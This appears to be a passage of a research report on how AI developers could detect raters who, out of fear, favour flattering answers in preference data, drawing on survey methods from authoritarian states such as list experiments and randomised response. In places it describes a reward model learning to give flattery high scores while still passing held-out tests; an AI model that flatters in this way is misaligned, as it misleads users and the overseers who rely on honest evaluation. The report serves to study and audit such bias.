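Developers could more easily break a loop between fear and training if they could detect fear in the ratings they already collect. They usually check for raters who contradict themselves or each other, as careless raters do. But frightened raters may be consistent and agree with each other, so these checks could miss them. The hardest rater to detect is one who judges most outputs honestly but, when one answer makes the system look better, always favours it.

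### Do raters agree with themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a real preference. The developer can show a rater the same item again in a later session, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or compare the rater's ratings of different items that involve the same value. A rater with a real preference should respond similarly each time.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves in PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, where they scored how harmful prompts were. They compared pairs of scores that the same person gave to very similar material. On a 100-point scale, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero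 to a reworded version of the same request.

Removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters tended to see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model. The change in verdicts also doesn't show that the remaining raters were more candid, since a rater who marks everything as harmful, for fear of being blamed for a missed danger, would be among the most consistent in the dataset.

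Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot catch a rater who consistently applies the wrong criterion, such as someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative". A rater whose criterion is "whatever the system would like" would also pass, because they would choose the flattering answer even if the question were repeated days later, reworded, or shown with the answers' positions swapped.

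Screening out inconsistent raters could make matters worse. Suppose a quarter of raters are frightened and always choose A, a flattering answer, while the rest are candid and each choose B, a frank one, 80% of the time. A candid rater who sees the pair twice has a 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% chance of giving the same answer both times, while a frightened rater always does. The developer shows everyone some repeated pairs like this one and drops anyone who contradicts themselves even once. The table gives the expected results on other such pairs.

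| Repeated pairs used for screening | Frightened share of remaining raters | Share of labels for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 60% |
| 1 | 33% | 54% |
| 2 | 42% | 46% |
| 3 | 51% | 39% |

Screening with two repeated pairs turns a majority for B into a majority for A. It would do less damage if the developer allowed a few contradictions or used repeated pairs on subjects where nobody is afraid.

Research on citizens also suggests that stable survey answers are weak evidence of political freedom. Pan and Xu (2025), in *Gauging preference stability under authoritarianism*, surveyed 891 urban adults in China and reached 55% of them again a month later. In four of six policy areas, the correlation between people's earlier and later answers was about 0.75, similar to results from democracies. Among Chinese university students, correlations over a year ranged from 0.59 to 0.67. Pan and Xu avoided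 politically sensitive questions to limit misreporting, so they did not test whether people who lie do so consistently.

Few developers could run these tests on the data they have. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because in more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

### Do raters agree with each other?

If a share p of raters choose B, two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table shows how this probability changes as more raters become too afraid to choose B.

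| Share of raters frightened | Agreement if 80% of candid raters choose B | Agreement if candid raters are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 50% |
| 25% | 52% | 53% |
| 50% | 52% | 63% |
| 75% | 68% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When candid raters are evenly split, any amount of fear raises agreement, and a developer might take the increase as a sign of better data. When most candid raters prefer B, agreement first falls and then rises as more raters become afraid. For example, the agreement rate is 68% when nobody is afraid and 80% of labels favour B. It is also 68% when three-quarters of raters are afraid and 80% of labels favour A.

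Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. *It's Up to Interpretation*, a 2026 conference paper, used language models to simulate annotators in different emotional states. The simulated annotators' preferences differed systematically by emotional state, but standard agreement measures could not distinguish these differences from random noise. Because the experiment used no human raters, it shows a limit of the agreement measures but not how people's moods affect their ratings.

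Testing a reward model on labels held back from its training has a similar weakness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the held-back labels come from the same affected raters, the test cannot reveal a bias those raters share. A model that has learned to give flattery high scores would do well on the test because it predicts what frightened raters choose. Even when the test labels are correct, accuracy falls only slightly when many of the training labels are wrong.

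### Do raters avoid some questions?

People can also avoid a risky question by saying "don't know". Political scientists have used this to build an index of self-censorship from the World Values Survey, which has covered almost 100 countries:

Index = share of sensitive questions skipped − share of harmless questions skipped

The sensitive questions concern confidence in the government, democracy and respect for human rights. The harmless ones concern trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in television. The index is the share of sensitive questions skipped minus the share of harmless ones skipped. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of people who skip questions because they have no opinion or find surveys difficult. If respondents skip 8% of the sensitive questions and 3% of the harmless ones, the index is 0.05.

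The index averaged 0.022 in authoritarian countries and 0.014 in full democracies. A few countries accounted for most of this small difference. China had high scores in its three most recent surveys, while Singapore and Zimbabwe showed little sign of self-censorship. Within China, scores were higher among women, older people, the less educated and people outside the Communist Party. The researchers reasoned that frightened people would often refuse to answer, so the low scores in most authoritarian countries gave reason to doubt that false praise is common. They also noted that the harshest governments do not allow such surveys.

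Critics object that not giving an opinion can also be risky. If everyone knows that supporters of the government say they have confidence in it, "don't know" looks like mild criticism. People who are slightly afraid may skip the question, but those who are very afraid will give the approved answer.

A simple model of this behaviour scores answers from 1 (the harshest criticism) to 5 (the warmest praise), with a refusal to answer at 3. A respondent's answer is a weighted average of their own view and the answer the government prefers, which is 5. The more they dislike lying, the more weight their own view gets, and the more they fear the consequences of honesty, the more weight the government's answer gets. If the harshest critic gives both concerns equal weight, the result is (1 + 5)/2 = 3, and they refuse to answer. If fear counts twice as much, the result is (1 + 2 × 5)/3 = 3.67, and the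 closest available answer is mild praise.

In a simulation of 2,000 countries based on this model, skipping first rose and then fell as repression increased. Three of the simulated countries had the same index of 0.042 and the same private opinions, with about 42% of people critical of the government. One was a democracy, one was a mildly repressive autocracy, and one was a highly repressive autocracy where nobody expressed any criticism.

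Real surveys contain similar patterns. In Uzbekistan, fewer than 3% of respondents expressed a lack of confidence in the government, and fewer than 2% skipped the question. In Pakistan in 2001, many people skipped the question, but more than half of respondents still said they had little or no confidence. These cases are consistent with the objection but don't prove it, because nobody knows what Uzbeks privately thought.

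The index can be used only if raters are allowed to skip comparisons. A higher skip rate on outputs about the system or its developer than on other outputs would be a reason for concern. A gap near zero would not be reassuring, because raters could either feel free to answer or be too afraid to skip.

### Do raters' answers fit together?

A person who lies only about sensitive subjects may contradict what they say elsewhere. *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* (Baik and Shen, 2025) uses latent profile analysis to look for such people. This method assumes that respondents belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own average answer to every question. The researcher chooses the number of groups, partly by comparing how well models with different numbers fit the data, and a computer estimates each group's size and average answers.

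Baik and Shen expect to find three kinds of people under an authoritarian government. True supporters approve of it throughout the survey, and candid critics disapprove throughout. Probable falsifiers answer like supporters on sensitive questions and like critics on milder ones. Baik and Shen first tried the method on 1,000 simulated respondents, about 30% of whom were falsifiers, and it classified 96% of them correctly. This was a favourable test because they had generated the data to match their theory.

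They then used a Chinese survey from 2006. While interviews were under way in Shanghai, the city's Communist Party chief was dismissed on corruption charges, which foreign media interpreted as a political purge. Baik and Shen compared people interviewed before and after the dismissal:

| Group | Before (119 people) | After (281 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent supporters | 63% | 65% |
| Candid critics | 37% | 6% |
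| Probable falsifiers | None found | 29% |

Many of the probable falsifiers agreed that it is always correct to follow the government, but disagreed that a court should follow the government's decision when the two differ. The share of supporters hardly changed after the dismissal, which suggests that critics had become more cautious. But the samples before and after it were made up of different people, and a larger sample makes small groups easier to detect. Baik and Shen also merged the four groups found before the dismissal and the six found after it into the three simpler categories.

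The method has to assume that inconsistent answers are a sign of lying. But a sincere person can support a government and still want independent courts, and someone who hides their opinion on every question will look like a true supporter. Baik and Shen therefore advise against using the results to judge individuals, and treat the same inconsistency across a large group as a clue to falsification.

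Applied to AI, the method might find raters who are strict about factual errors in history or cookery but lenient about equally serious errors that favour the system. A rater who lies only about the system would stand out, even though they pass the consistency checks. But raters who are fond of the system, or who think criticism of it is usually unfair, might show the same pattern. The method would miss someone who gives everything high ratings to be safe.

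An event that could make raters more cautious would provide better evidence, as the dismissal did in Shanghai. For example, if a platform closed the accounts of several harsh raters, the developer could check whether a lenient group appeared among the raters who knew about the closures. The developer would also have to rule out the effects of other changes made at the same time, such as a new model or new instructions.

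### Are fast answers more honest?

Rating times may not reliably reveal fear. Frightened raters could be slower, because lying might take longer than telling the truth if the liar has to suppress one answer and produce another. But people also slow down when two outputs are long or hard to compare, and a frightened rater with a simple rule, such as "never choose the criticism", can rate quickly without reading closely.

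Surveys have not produced a reliable rule for judging honesty from response times. In one telephone survey, people gave less socially desirable answers more quickly when they chose from categories or a scale, but more slowly when they had to give a number. *Time Pressure Can Squeeze the Truth* describes an experiment in which the psychologist John Protzko's team asked 1,500 Americans ten questions that measure how favourably people present themselves. Half had to answer each question within 11 seconds, while the others had to wait at least 11 seconds. The hurried group presented themselves more favourably. The result has been replicated five times and challenges the idea that quick answers reveal what people really think.

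Implicit association tests use speed in a more controlled way. In a version for a single subject, people sort words on a screen by pressing one of two keys. In one round, the word "government" shares a key with words such as "reliable" and "honest", and in another it shares a key with their opposites. The usual score is:

D = (average time when paired with bad words − average time when paired with good words) / standard deviation of the times

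If someone takes 800 milliseconds with the bad words and 700 with the good ones, and the standard deviation is 250, they score 0.4. A positive score means they link the government more readily with good words than with bad ones. The test is supposed to be harder to fake than a survey because it leaves little time to think.

Truex and Tavana, in *Implicit attitudes toward an authoritarian regime*, used such a test in Egypt and found that about 58% of respondents had positive implicit attitudes towards President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. Government employees and Coptic Christians were more likely than others to praise Sisi openly but score negative or neutral on the test. The link between people's scores and their stated views was also weaker than in comparable research on democratic leaders. Truex and Tavana interpret this as evidence that Egyptians were managing how they appeared to others.

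A test of 1,543 internet users in China found that about 84% scored positively for trust in the government. The scores had almost no correlation with the trust that participants reported in a survey. People who generally adapt their behaviour to impress others reported more trust in the survey but did not score higher on the test, which suggests that the test avoids some forms of misreporting.

A quick favourable response may still come from fear. People who have learned over many years that criticism is dangerous may link the government with good words out of habit, whatever they think of it. They may also suspect that the state is monitoring the test computer. List experiments in China, which let people answer indirectly, have found much less support for the government than direct questions do, so the favourable scores may not all be sincere.

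Another drawback of implicit tests is that they measure a general attitude to a subject, while developers training a reward model need to know which of two answers is better. A rater could feel warmly about an assistant and still privately think a particular answer was poor. The test is also a separate task, so developers could not apply it to ratings they have already collected.

### Do ratings change with working conditions?

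Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for what they call rater state shift, a lasting change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-control caused by the conditions of the work. Their main example is the strain of reading distressing material. They suggest that strained raters come to favour answers that validate a person's feelings immediately and leave practical advice for later. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results yet.

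If the hypothesis is right, a rater's choices should drift during a session or as they see more distressing content. Raters who work under the same conditions should also change together, for instance after a contractor introduces a new policy. The hypothesis would lose support if ratings stayed stable once researchers had accounted for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions.

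Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for unconditional validation increases with their exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires records that only companies and their contractors hold. The planned pilot study will examine AI outputs instead. It will give 200 prompts to versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, from three successive stages of training, and collect five answers to each. The prompts are divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects, and cases where it is unclear whether the model should offer support or refuse.

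The pilot will show whether the researchers can measure this style of answer reliably, but not whether raters' working conditions caused the style, because the stages also differ in their training data and methods. A company may also have trained its model to sound warm on purpose.

Strain also differs from fear because an exhausted rater may sincerely prefer the comforting answer, even if they might have rated it differently after a rest. Checking for drift could still help detect fear, because a new threat should affect the ratings of the people who hear about it. It would miss raters who were afraid from their first day and never changed.

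### What a platform would have to record

Public preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers and the label, often with a time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these datasets do not reliably identify the rater and seldom record workload, breaks or previous tasks. The table lists what a platform would need for each check and the possible warning signs. These warning signs are inferences from the evidence above, and nobody has tested them on frightened raters.

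| Check | What to record | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, reworded or reordered items | Rater, session, wording and position of each answer | Raters are unusually consistent in favouring the system, compared with equally close choices on neutral subjects |
| Agreement | Every individual label, with the rater's employer or contractor | Agreement is much higher on outputs about the system than on equally difficult neutral ones |
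| Skipping | Every rating request, including those that raters ignored, skipped or marked as a tie | Raters skip more often when an output concerns the system or its developer |
| Answer patterns | Many graded ratings per person, with the subject of each output | A group is strict on neutral subjects but lenient towards the system |
| Response times | Time on screen, length of the outputs and any change of answer before submission | Raters often switch from the frank answer to the flattering one |
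| Implicit tests | Timed responses from a separate task | Raters with insecure contracts praise the system more than their test scores would suggest |
| Drift | Order of tasks, breaks, exposure to distressing content, and dates of policy changes | Ratings of the system rise together after a threat or a new rule |

Each of these patterns could have a cause other than fear. Raters may agree about the system because they have all seen the same obvious fault in its rival, and they may skip questions about its developer because they know nothing about the company. Finding these patterns would justify a closer look, but the developer would still not know which labels to correct or by how much.

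Most of the checks also require a platform to link each rater to a long record of their choices. A rater who learns that the platform stores every hesitation and change of mind has more reason to worry about giving an honest answer. The checks could therefore create some of the fear they are meant to detect, particularly if the people who read the records also decide who gets more work.

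## What is a list experiment, and would it reveal what raters hide?

A list experiment hides each person's answer in a count, whereas most checks on rating data need detailed records of each rater. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in 1984 to study drug use, and political scientists now prefer it to other indirect ways of asking sensitive questions. Buckley and colleagues, for example, used it to estimate support for Putin. The evidence on how well it works comes from citizens, voters and taxpayers, so we can only infer its value for people who rate AI systems.

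### How a count hides an answer

Blair and colleagues explain the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans about the 2007 election. Interviewers read the control group four statements about ordinary campaign events, such as seeing a politician's posters nearby or following the campaign in a newspaper, and asked each person how many had happened to them. A treatment group heard the same four statements and a fifth, about receiving money from a party or politician. Someone in this group who answered "two" might have taken money, or might only have seen posters and read newspapers.

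Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the four shared statements should apply about equally often in each. The fifth statement should therefore account for any difference between the average counts, apart from chance:

Estimated share = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

The averages in Kenya were 1.93 and 1.73, so this difference-in-means estimate implies that about 20% of people had received money. A third group heard a different fifth statement, that they had voted for a party because it gave them money. Their average was 1.96, which implies that 23% had done so. Chance can explain the implausible result that more people sold their votes than received money, because each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points.

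### Two assumptions

The estimate is correct on average if two assumptions hold. People who see the sensitive item must count it if, and only if, it applies to them. Adding the item also must not change how they answer the other items. For instance, a rater who sees a statement about dishonest ratings might become wary and stop counting a harmless complaint about the instructions.

The first assumption is most likely to fail at the ends of the scale. If all four control statements and the sensitive one apply to someone, an honest answer of five reveals that the sensitive one applies. That person may say "four" instead, which researchers call a ceiling effect. An answer of zero can also be dangerous when the sensitive item is something people are supposed to affirm, such as support for a president. A critic may then say "one" instead, which is called a floor effect.

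Miller advised mixing common and rare control statements, and choosing ones that seldom apply to the same person, so that few people have to answer that none or all of the statements apply to them. However, a list does not disguise the subject of the research, because everyone in the treatment group reads the sensitive statement.

### The cost in precision

The variance of a list estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately:

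[π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / N

N is the number of people, half of them in each group, and π is the true share of people with the sensitive trait. V is the variance of the control counts. C is the covariance between the control count and the sensitive trait, which is positive if people with the trait tend to have higher control counts.

In the experiments that Blair and colleagues reviewed, V averaged 0.75 and C averaged 0.025. If half of 2,000 people have the trait, the formula's numerator is 3.35 and the standard error is 4.09 percentage points. A direct question to the same 2,000 people has a standard error of 1.10 points. The list estimate's variance is about 14 times larger, so a list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise. Most of this imprecision comes from the control statements, since the term 4V accounts for 3 of the 3.35.

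A direct question can give a precise estimate that is still wrong, so the better method depends on how much people misreport when asked directly. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), American Political Science Review 114(4)* corrects ten numbers in the article and gives the thresholds. With 1,000 people, a list experiment is likely to come closer to the truth only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points.

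Showing that people misreport takes even more data, because researchers must compare two uncertain estimates. With 1,000 people, the bias must exceed 16 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues examined, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have given a more accurate answer.

In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different control statements. Half the people see the sensitive item on the first list and half see it on the second, so each person is in the treatment group for one list and the control group for the other. Averaging the two estimates roughly halves the variance, which reduces the standard error for 2,000 people to about 2.9 points.

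The two lists should also give the same estimate, so a large difference suggests that people misunderstood the task or didn't answer truthfully. Chuang, Dupas, Huillery and Seban proposed this kind of check. A World Bank blog describes their paper as adding to the pessimism about indirect questions.

### Support for authoritarian governments

Blair and colleagues combined 21 studies in which researchers expected people to exaggerate their support for an authoritarian government. In the corrected figures, support averaged 14.2 points higher with direct questions than with lists. The gap varied widely, and their model predicts that the middle half of true gaps lies between 4.5 and 23.9 points. In another 13 studies, people admitted to critical views about 8 points less often when asked directly. The average gaps for racial and religious prejudice were too small to distinguish from zero.

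The contrast is consistent with people hiding their opinions from governments they fear. But a gap between a list and a direct question measures misreporting only if the list's two assumptions hold. If lists tend to give low estimates for popular items, the method could account for some of the 14.2 points.

Researchers can test for this with a placebo, which is a list experiment about a harmless item. People have no reason to lie about such an item, so any gap between their direct answers and the list estimate comes from the method. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, used placebos alongside their list experiments in Russia.

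In January 2015, 86% of Russians told interviewers that they supported Vladimir Putin. When respondents instead reported only how many politicians on a list they supported, the average was 1.11 for a list of three others and 1.92 for the same list with Putin added, which implies 81% support. The difference between 86% and 81% was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that most of his support was sincere.

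Floor effects could have hidden a much bigger gap. If everyone in the treatment group who claimed to support exactly one politician had really supported none, Putin's support would have been 44%. This is an extreme assumption, and the researchers found little evidence of floor effects, but the estimate can depend heavily on people's willingness to answer "zero".

A 2015 list experiment in Russia measured support for Fidel Castro, the former leader of Cuba, as a placebo test. The list estimate was 9 points lower than the 60% who said they supported him when asked directly, although few Russians would have had reason to lie about him. Researchers call this error artificial deflation.

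People may overlook some items when they count. Suppose this lowers each politician's chance of being counted by 6 percentage points. The average then falls by 0.18 on a list of three and 0.24 on a list of four, so the estimate is 6 points too low. In the Castro experiment, members of the control group supported an average of 1.32 of the three other leaders when asked about each one separately, but reported only 1.14 from the list, a shortfall of 0.18.

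The later surveys had much larger gaps, for harmless figures as well as for Putin:

| Survey | Putin, direct | Putin, lists | Harmless figure, direct | Harmless figure, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (two surveys) | 86–88% | 79–81% | Castro, 60% | 51% |
| November 2020 | 63% | 50–54% | – | – |
| February 2021 | 63% | 40% | – | – |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | Castro, 56% | 34% |
| June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | Leonid Brezhnev, 61%; Pavel Grudinin, 30% | 39%; 18% |
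| June 2022 | 84% | 63% (names), 55% (statements) | Castro, 54% | 40% (names), 23% (statements) |

The lists are weak evidence that Russians were pretending to support Putin. They put the share doing so at around 20%, but the placebo lists gave a similar share for Castro and for Brezhnev, a Soviet leader who died in 1982.

Careless guessing doesn't explain the pattern well. A random answer is half a point higher, on average, when the list has one more item, so guessing pulls every estimate towards 50%. But the estimate for Grudinin, a businessman and former Communist candidate, moved away from 50%, from 30% to 18%.

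Some lists in the June 2022 survey used statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", instead of names. These lists produced the largest gaps, 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. This is discouraging for an audit of raters, which would also have to use statements.

One remedy is to subtract the placebo's gap from the gap of interest. In June 2022, this leaves 7 points of possible falsification on the lists of names and −2 on the lists of statements, neither clearly different from zero. Frye and colleagues cautiously conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as polls suggested. They accept that the error may differ in size between politicians, which would make the placebo correction unreliable. The error can also change direction. In the online experiment by Buckley and colleagues, the list appeared to overstate Putin's support.

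An error that stays constant cancels out when researchers compare two lists, so list experiments may be better at measuring how support differs between groups than at measuring the level of support.

### Larger gaps in China

Two online surveys in China in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 respondents, found larger gaps than most studies elsewhere. When asked directly, about 94% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, and 85–89% said China's system of government was best. The list experiments gave estimates of 65–70% and just over 50%.

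The published article gives the average overstatement of support as 28.5 points in its introduction and 25.5 points in its conclusion. The rounded results for its three questions about support imply an average of about 30 points, so 28.5 is probably the right figure.

The Chinese gap is no larger than the gap for Castro in Russia when the lists there used statements. The Chinese lists also used statements, and the main article describes no placebo, so the method itself could have caused much of the Chinese gap.

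Two other results are harder to attribute to the method. In the list experiment, nearly 40% of people agreed that fear of the consequences would keep them from protesting. When asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest gave fear as their reason. If people had overlooked items on the list, the list estimate would have been lower. Guessing could have raised it from 8% to 40% only if three-quarters of people had answered at random. But the direct question had two steps, which may explain some of the difference.

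The lists also reversed which group appeared to support Xi more. When asked directly, ethnic minorities expressed more support than the Han majority, but on the lists Han support was about 20 points higher. An error that affected both groups equally could not have caused this reversal. The result fits the view that minorities, who face harsher repression, had more to fear from an honest answer.

The researchers regard their list estimates as upper limits on support, since people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either. An earlier list experiment in a face-to-face survey in China found no falsification. Interviewers have reported that some people count the items on their fingers, which can reveal the answers the list is supposed to hide.

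### Tests against official records

Confused or careless answers can raise a list experiment's estimate of a sensitive behaviour. Researchers therefore take a risk when they assume, as they usually do, that a list has worked if it gives a higher estimate than a direct question. To tell whether more honest answers or mistaken ones raised the estimate, they need to know the truth about each respondent.

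Kuhn and Vivyan (2021), in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, had this information for voting. They used surveys of 3,455 New Zealanders and 3,189 Londoners after the 2017 general elections, and checked official records to see who had voted. They found a definite record for almost all of the New Zealanders and for 2,595 of the Londoners.

They could not check individual answers to the list, so they divided people into voters and non-voters and estimated the rate of non-voting in each group. With a perfect list, the estimates would be 0% for voters and 100% for non-voters.

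| Share that the method got wrong | New Zealand, direct | New Zealand, list | London, direct | London, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters measured as non-voters | 0.2% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| Non-voters measured as voters | 29% | 39% | 27% | 43% |

The lists did not lead more non-voters to tell the truth. The increases in the second row are uncertain because the samples contained few non-voters, but nothing suggests an improvement. The lists also wrongly counted some voters as non-voters, which the direct questions almost never did. Overall accuracy was 7 points lower with the list in New Zealand and 8 points lower in London.

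Researchers without the voting records would have reached the opposite conclusion. In New Zealand, the direct question understated non-voting by about 16 points, while the list understated it by about 10. The results in London were similar. The list came closer because its errors among voters happened to offset some of the non-voters it missed. Both lists also passed the standard tests for violated assumptions.

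Some respondents seem to have given a plausible number without working it out. In London, 12% of people answered the list quickly and could recall neither its first nor its last item. The list was much less accurate for them than for everyone else, for whom it was about as accurate as the direct question.

Kuhn and Vivyan estimate that between 7% and 14% of people answered the lists carelessly. If 14% of raters guess at random, the estimated rate of false praise will be 7% even when no rater gives any, which could mislead a developer.

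A list can still misclassify fewer people than a direct question if enough people would lie when asked directly. Suppose the list removes all deliberate lying and careless people guess at random. The list will then misclassify fewer people if the share who would lie when asked directly is more than half the share who guess. With 14% guessing, more than 7% of the whole group would have to lie. In the two surveys, only about 2–4% of people were non-voters who lied.

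The other test concerned tax, where lying is more common. Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025), in *Lies in disguise*, interviewed 3,383 businesses in Uganda and compared their answers with the records of two tax authorities. They tested a list experiment, a direct question, randomised response (which uses chance to protect the answer) and a method that rewards people for truthful answers.

The four methods gave very different estimates of tax evasion but were about equally accurate. Some got more evaders to admit evasion but also led more honest taxpayers to report it. Earlier in 2025, Bursztyn and colleagues described a worse result for the list, with about 18% of reports of evasion being false, compared with 5% for the direct question. They attribute the difference to the list's complexity and to misunderstanding. The list did not improve accuracy in either account, though the accounts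 differ on how much it reduced accuracy.

### When people hide opposite views

A list experiment can also miss falsification when some people hide a belief and others hide their doubts about it. Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, use the example of claims that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Democrats who believe the claims and Republicans who doubt them may both be reluctant to say so.

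Raters may also have opposing reasons to misreport. Suppose 50 of 100 raters privately think an assistant is good. Fifteen of the critics praise it because they fear losing work, and fifteen of the admirers criticise it because they expect high scores to help it replace them. The developer would find 50% approval both by asking directly and by running a list experiment that worked perfectly, so comparing the two results would not reveal that 30 raters had lied.

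Hatz and Randahl simulated surveys with groups like these. The estimates of sensitivity bias moved towards zero, and a common diagnostic test wrongly indicated that the list experiment had failed. The test is valid only if nobody confesses falsely when asked directly, but a rater who is afraid to express approval has a reason to confess falsely.

They advise researchers to consider in advance which groups might misreport in which direction, and to analyse them separately. This requires large samples. According to Blair and colleagues, a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if the difference exceeds about 20 points.

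### A list audit of raters

A developer could avoid the problem of opposing groups by asking about falsification itself. The sensitive item could be "I rate this assistant higher than I think it deserves". Raters who mark the assistant down would not agree with this, so they would not cancel out those who mark it up. A separate experiment could replace "higher" with "lower" to estimate how many raters mark it down.

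The item would not show why raters exaggerate. Some may do it out of kindness, and others because they are following guidelines they disagree with. Another experiment could use the item "I worry that a low rating could count against me", which would measure fear more directly. Each new item would need its own sample of raters.

These lists could form a double list experiment:

| List 1 | List 2 |
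|---|---|
| I prefer tasks with detailed rules. | I find short answers easier to judge. |
| I prefer to rely on my own judgement. | I like answers that go into detail. |
| I would like more time for each task. | I would like more variety in my tasks. |
| I enjoy rating poetry. | I enjoy rating computer code. |

Half the raters, chosen at random, would see the sensitive item on List 1, and the rest would see it on List 2. All the control statements are opinions, so the platform could not look up the answers and subtract them from a rater's count. People seldom agree with both of the first two statements on either list, so most raters' counts should fall below the maximum.

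The number of control statements that raters agree with still needs to vary. Suppose 90% of raters agree with exactly two control statements, 5% with one and 5% with three, and a quarter of each group exaggerates its ratings. The estimate would be precise, but a rater who answered "three" on the longer list would have an 86% chance of being one of those who exaggerate. A cautious rater might notice this and answer "two". The developer should therefore test the control statements on a small group first, and accept some loss of precision to protect privacy.

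The audit would also need a placebo. A good one is "I have worked on this platform for more than two years", because the platform can calculate the true share from its own records. The developer can choose the number of years so that this share is close to the expected rate of exaggeration. Half the raters would answer the placebo lists and the other half the sensitive ones.

The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error for a double list, assuming that a quarter of raters exaggerate and that the control counts vary as much as in past experiments.

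| Total raters | Everyone answers the sensitive lists | Half answer placebo lists, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±18 points | ±36 points |
| 1,000 | ±8 points | ±16 points |
| 2,000 | ±6 points | ±11 points |
| 5,000 | ±4 points | ±7 points |
| 10,000 | ±3 points | ±5 points |

The correction doubles the margin of error because only half the raters answer the sensitive lists and the placebo adds sampling error. A contractor with 200 raters could learn very little from the audit, while a large platform or the operator of a popular chatbot could recruit enough people.

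Suppose 10,000 raters take part, and the sensitive lists give an estimate that 24% of them exaggerate. According to the platform's records, 25% of raters have been there for more than two years, but the estimate from the placebo lists is only 19%. The method seems to lower estimates by 6 points, so the corrected rate of exaggeration is 30%, with a range of about 25% to 35%. Several placebos would be safer than one, because the error can differ between them. In the June 2021 Russian survey, it was 22 points for Brezhnev and 12 for Grudinin.

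Individual privacy might not be enough to make raters candid. The platform would still learn how common exaggeration was in the group, and raters might expect it to drop a contractor whose staff admitted to false ratings. A rater could omit the sensitive item from their count to protect colleagues, even if nobody could trace the answer. An independent organisation could reduce this risk by running the audit across several contractors and publishing only the combined result.

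### From a share of raters to a single label

The audit would estimate how many raters exaggerate, but not who they are, how often they do it or which outputs they favour. Suppose it finds that 300 of 1,000 raters exaggerate, and that 600 of the 1,000 choose A over B in each of two comparisons. The first compares two soup recipes, and the 60% who choose A sincerely prefer it. The second compares a flattering answer, A, with a frank one, B. All 300 raters who exaggerate choose A out of fear, while only 300 of the other 700 (43%) choose it.

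Candid raters therefore prefer A in the first comparison and B in the second. The audit result and the recorded choices are the same for both comparisons, so the developer cannot tell which label to trust. Reducing the weight of every label by 30% would not help, because it would leave A ahead in both.

The developer could apply the list method to the outputs themselves. Raters would see several answers, with or without the flattering one, and say how many they thought were good. This would estimate how many people privately approved of the flattering answer, but it would take thousands of responses for each answer tested. At 2,000 responses per comparison, the 160,800 pairs in the Anthropic data that Wu used would need more than 320 million. The method is practical only for a few important outputs, such as answers about the system's own faults.

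The audit could still help a developer rule out some errors by setting an upper limit on misreporting. Suppose 60% of labels favour A, raters who exaggerate always choose A, and their true preferences split the same way as everyone else's. Then a majority can truly prefer B only if more than 20% of raters exaggerate. If the audit estimates that 10% do, with a margin of error of 10 points or less, the developer can be fairly confident that most raters prefer A. With the placebo correction, this would take about 2,500 raters, who would all have to trust the list enough to report their counts honestly.

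## What is randomised response, and could a reward model be trained on it?

A list experiment can estimate how many raters exaggerate, but it leaves the developer with the same labels as before. In randomised response, chance changes some answers, and only the respondent knows whether theirs was changed. The researcher knows how often this happens on average and can remove its effect from the total. Because the method protects each answer separately, a developer could collect protected labels and train on them. Survey researchers developed the method for yes-or-no questions, and machine learning researchers now apply the same arithmetic to preference labels.

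### Hiding an answer behind chance

Stanley Warner proposed the method in *Randomized Response* in 1965. He argued that people who refuse a sensitive question or answer it falsely might tell the truth if they could keep their privacy. In his design, the respondent sees a statement and its opposite, such as "I rate this assistant higher than I think it deserves" and "I do not rate this assistant higher than I think it deserves". They throw a die in private. On a one or a two, they say whether the first statement is true, and on any other number they say whether the second is. The interviewer hears "true" or "false" but does not know which statement it refers to.

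Suppose 600 raters take part. If none of them exaggerated, about 400 would say "true", because two-thirds of them would be responding to the opposite statement. If all of them exaggerated, about 200 would. A count of 340 is three-tenths of the way from 400 to 200, so an estimated 30% of raters exaggerate.

The forced-response version needs only one question. DRZE's *Randomized response*, a page from a German bioethics centre, describes a survey on doping in which people whose mothers were born between January and April had to answer "yes" whatever the truth. The researchers didn't know the mothers' birthdays, but they knew how common births are in those months. If a third of 900 people have mothers born in those months, 300 have to say "yes". A total of 360 "yes" answers would then mean that 60 of the other 600, or 10%, had taken drugs.

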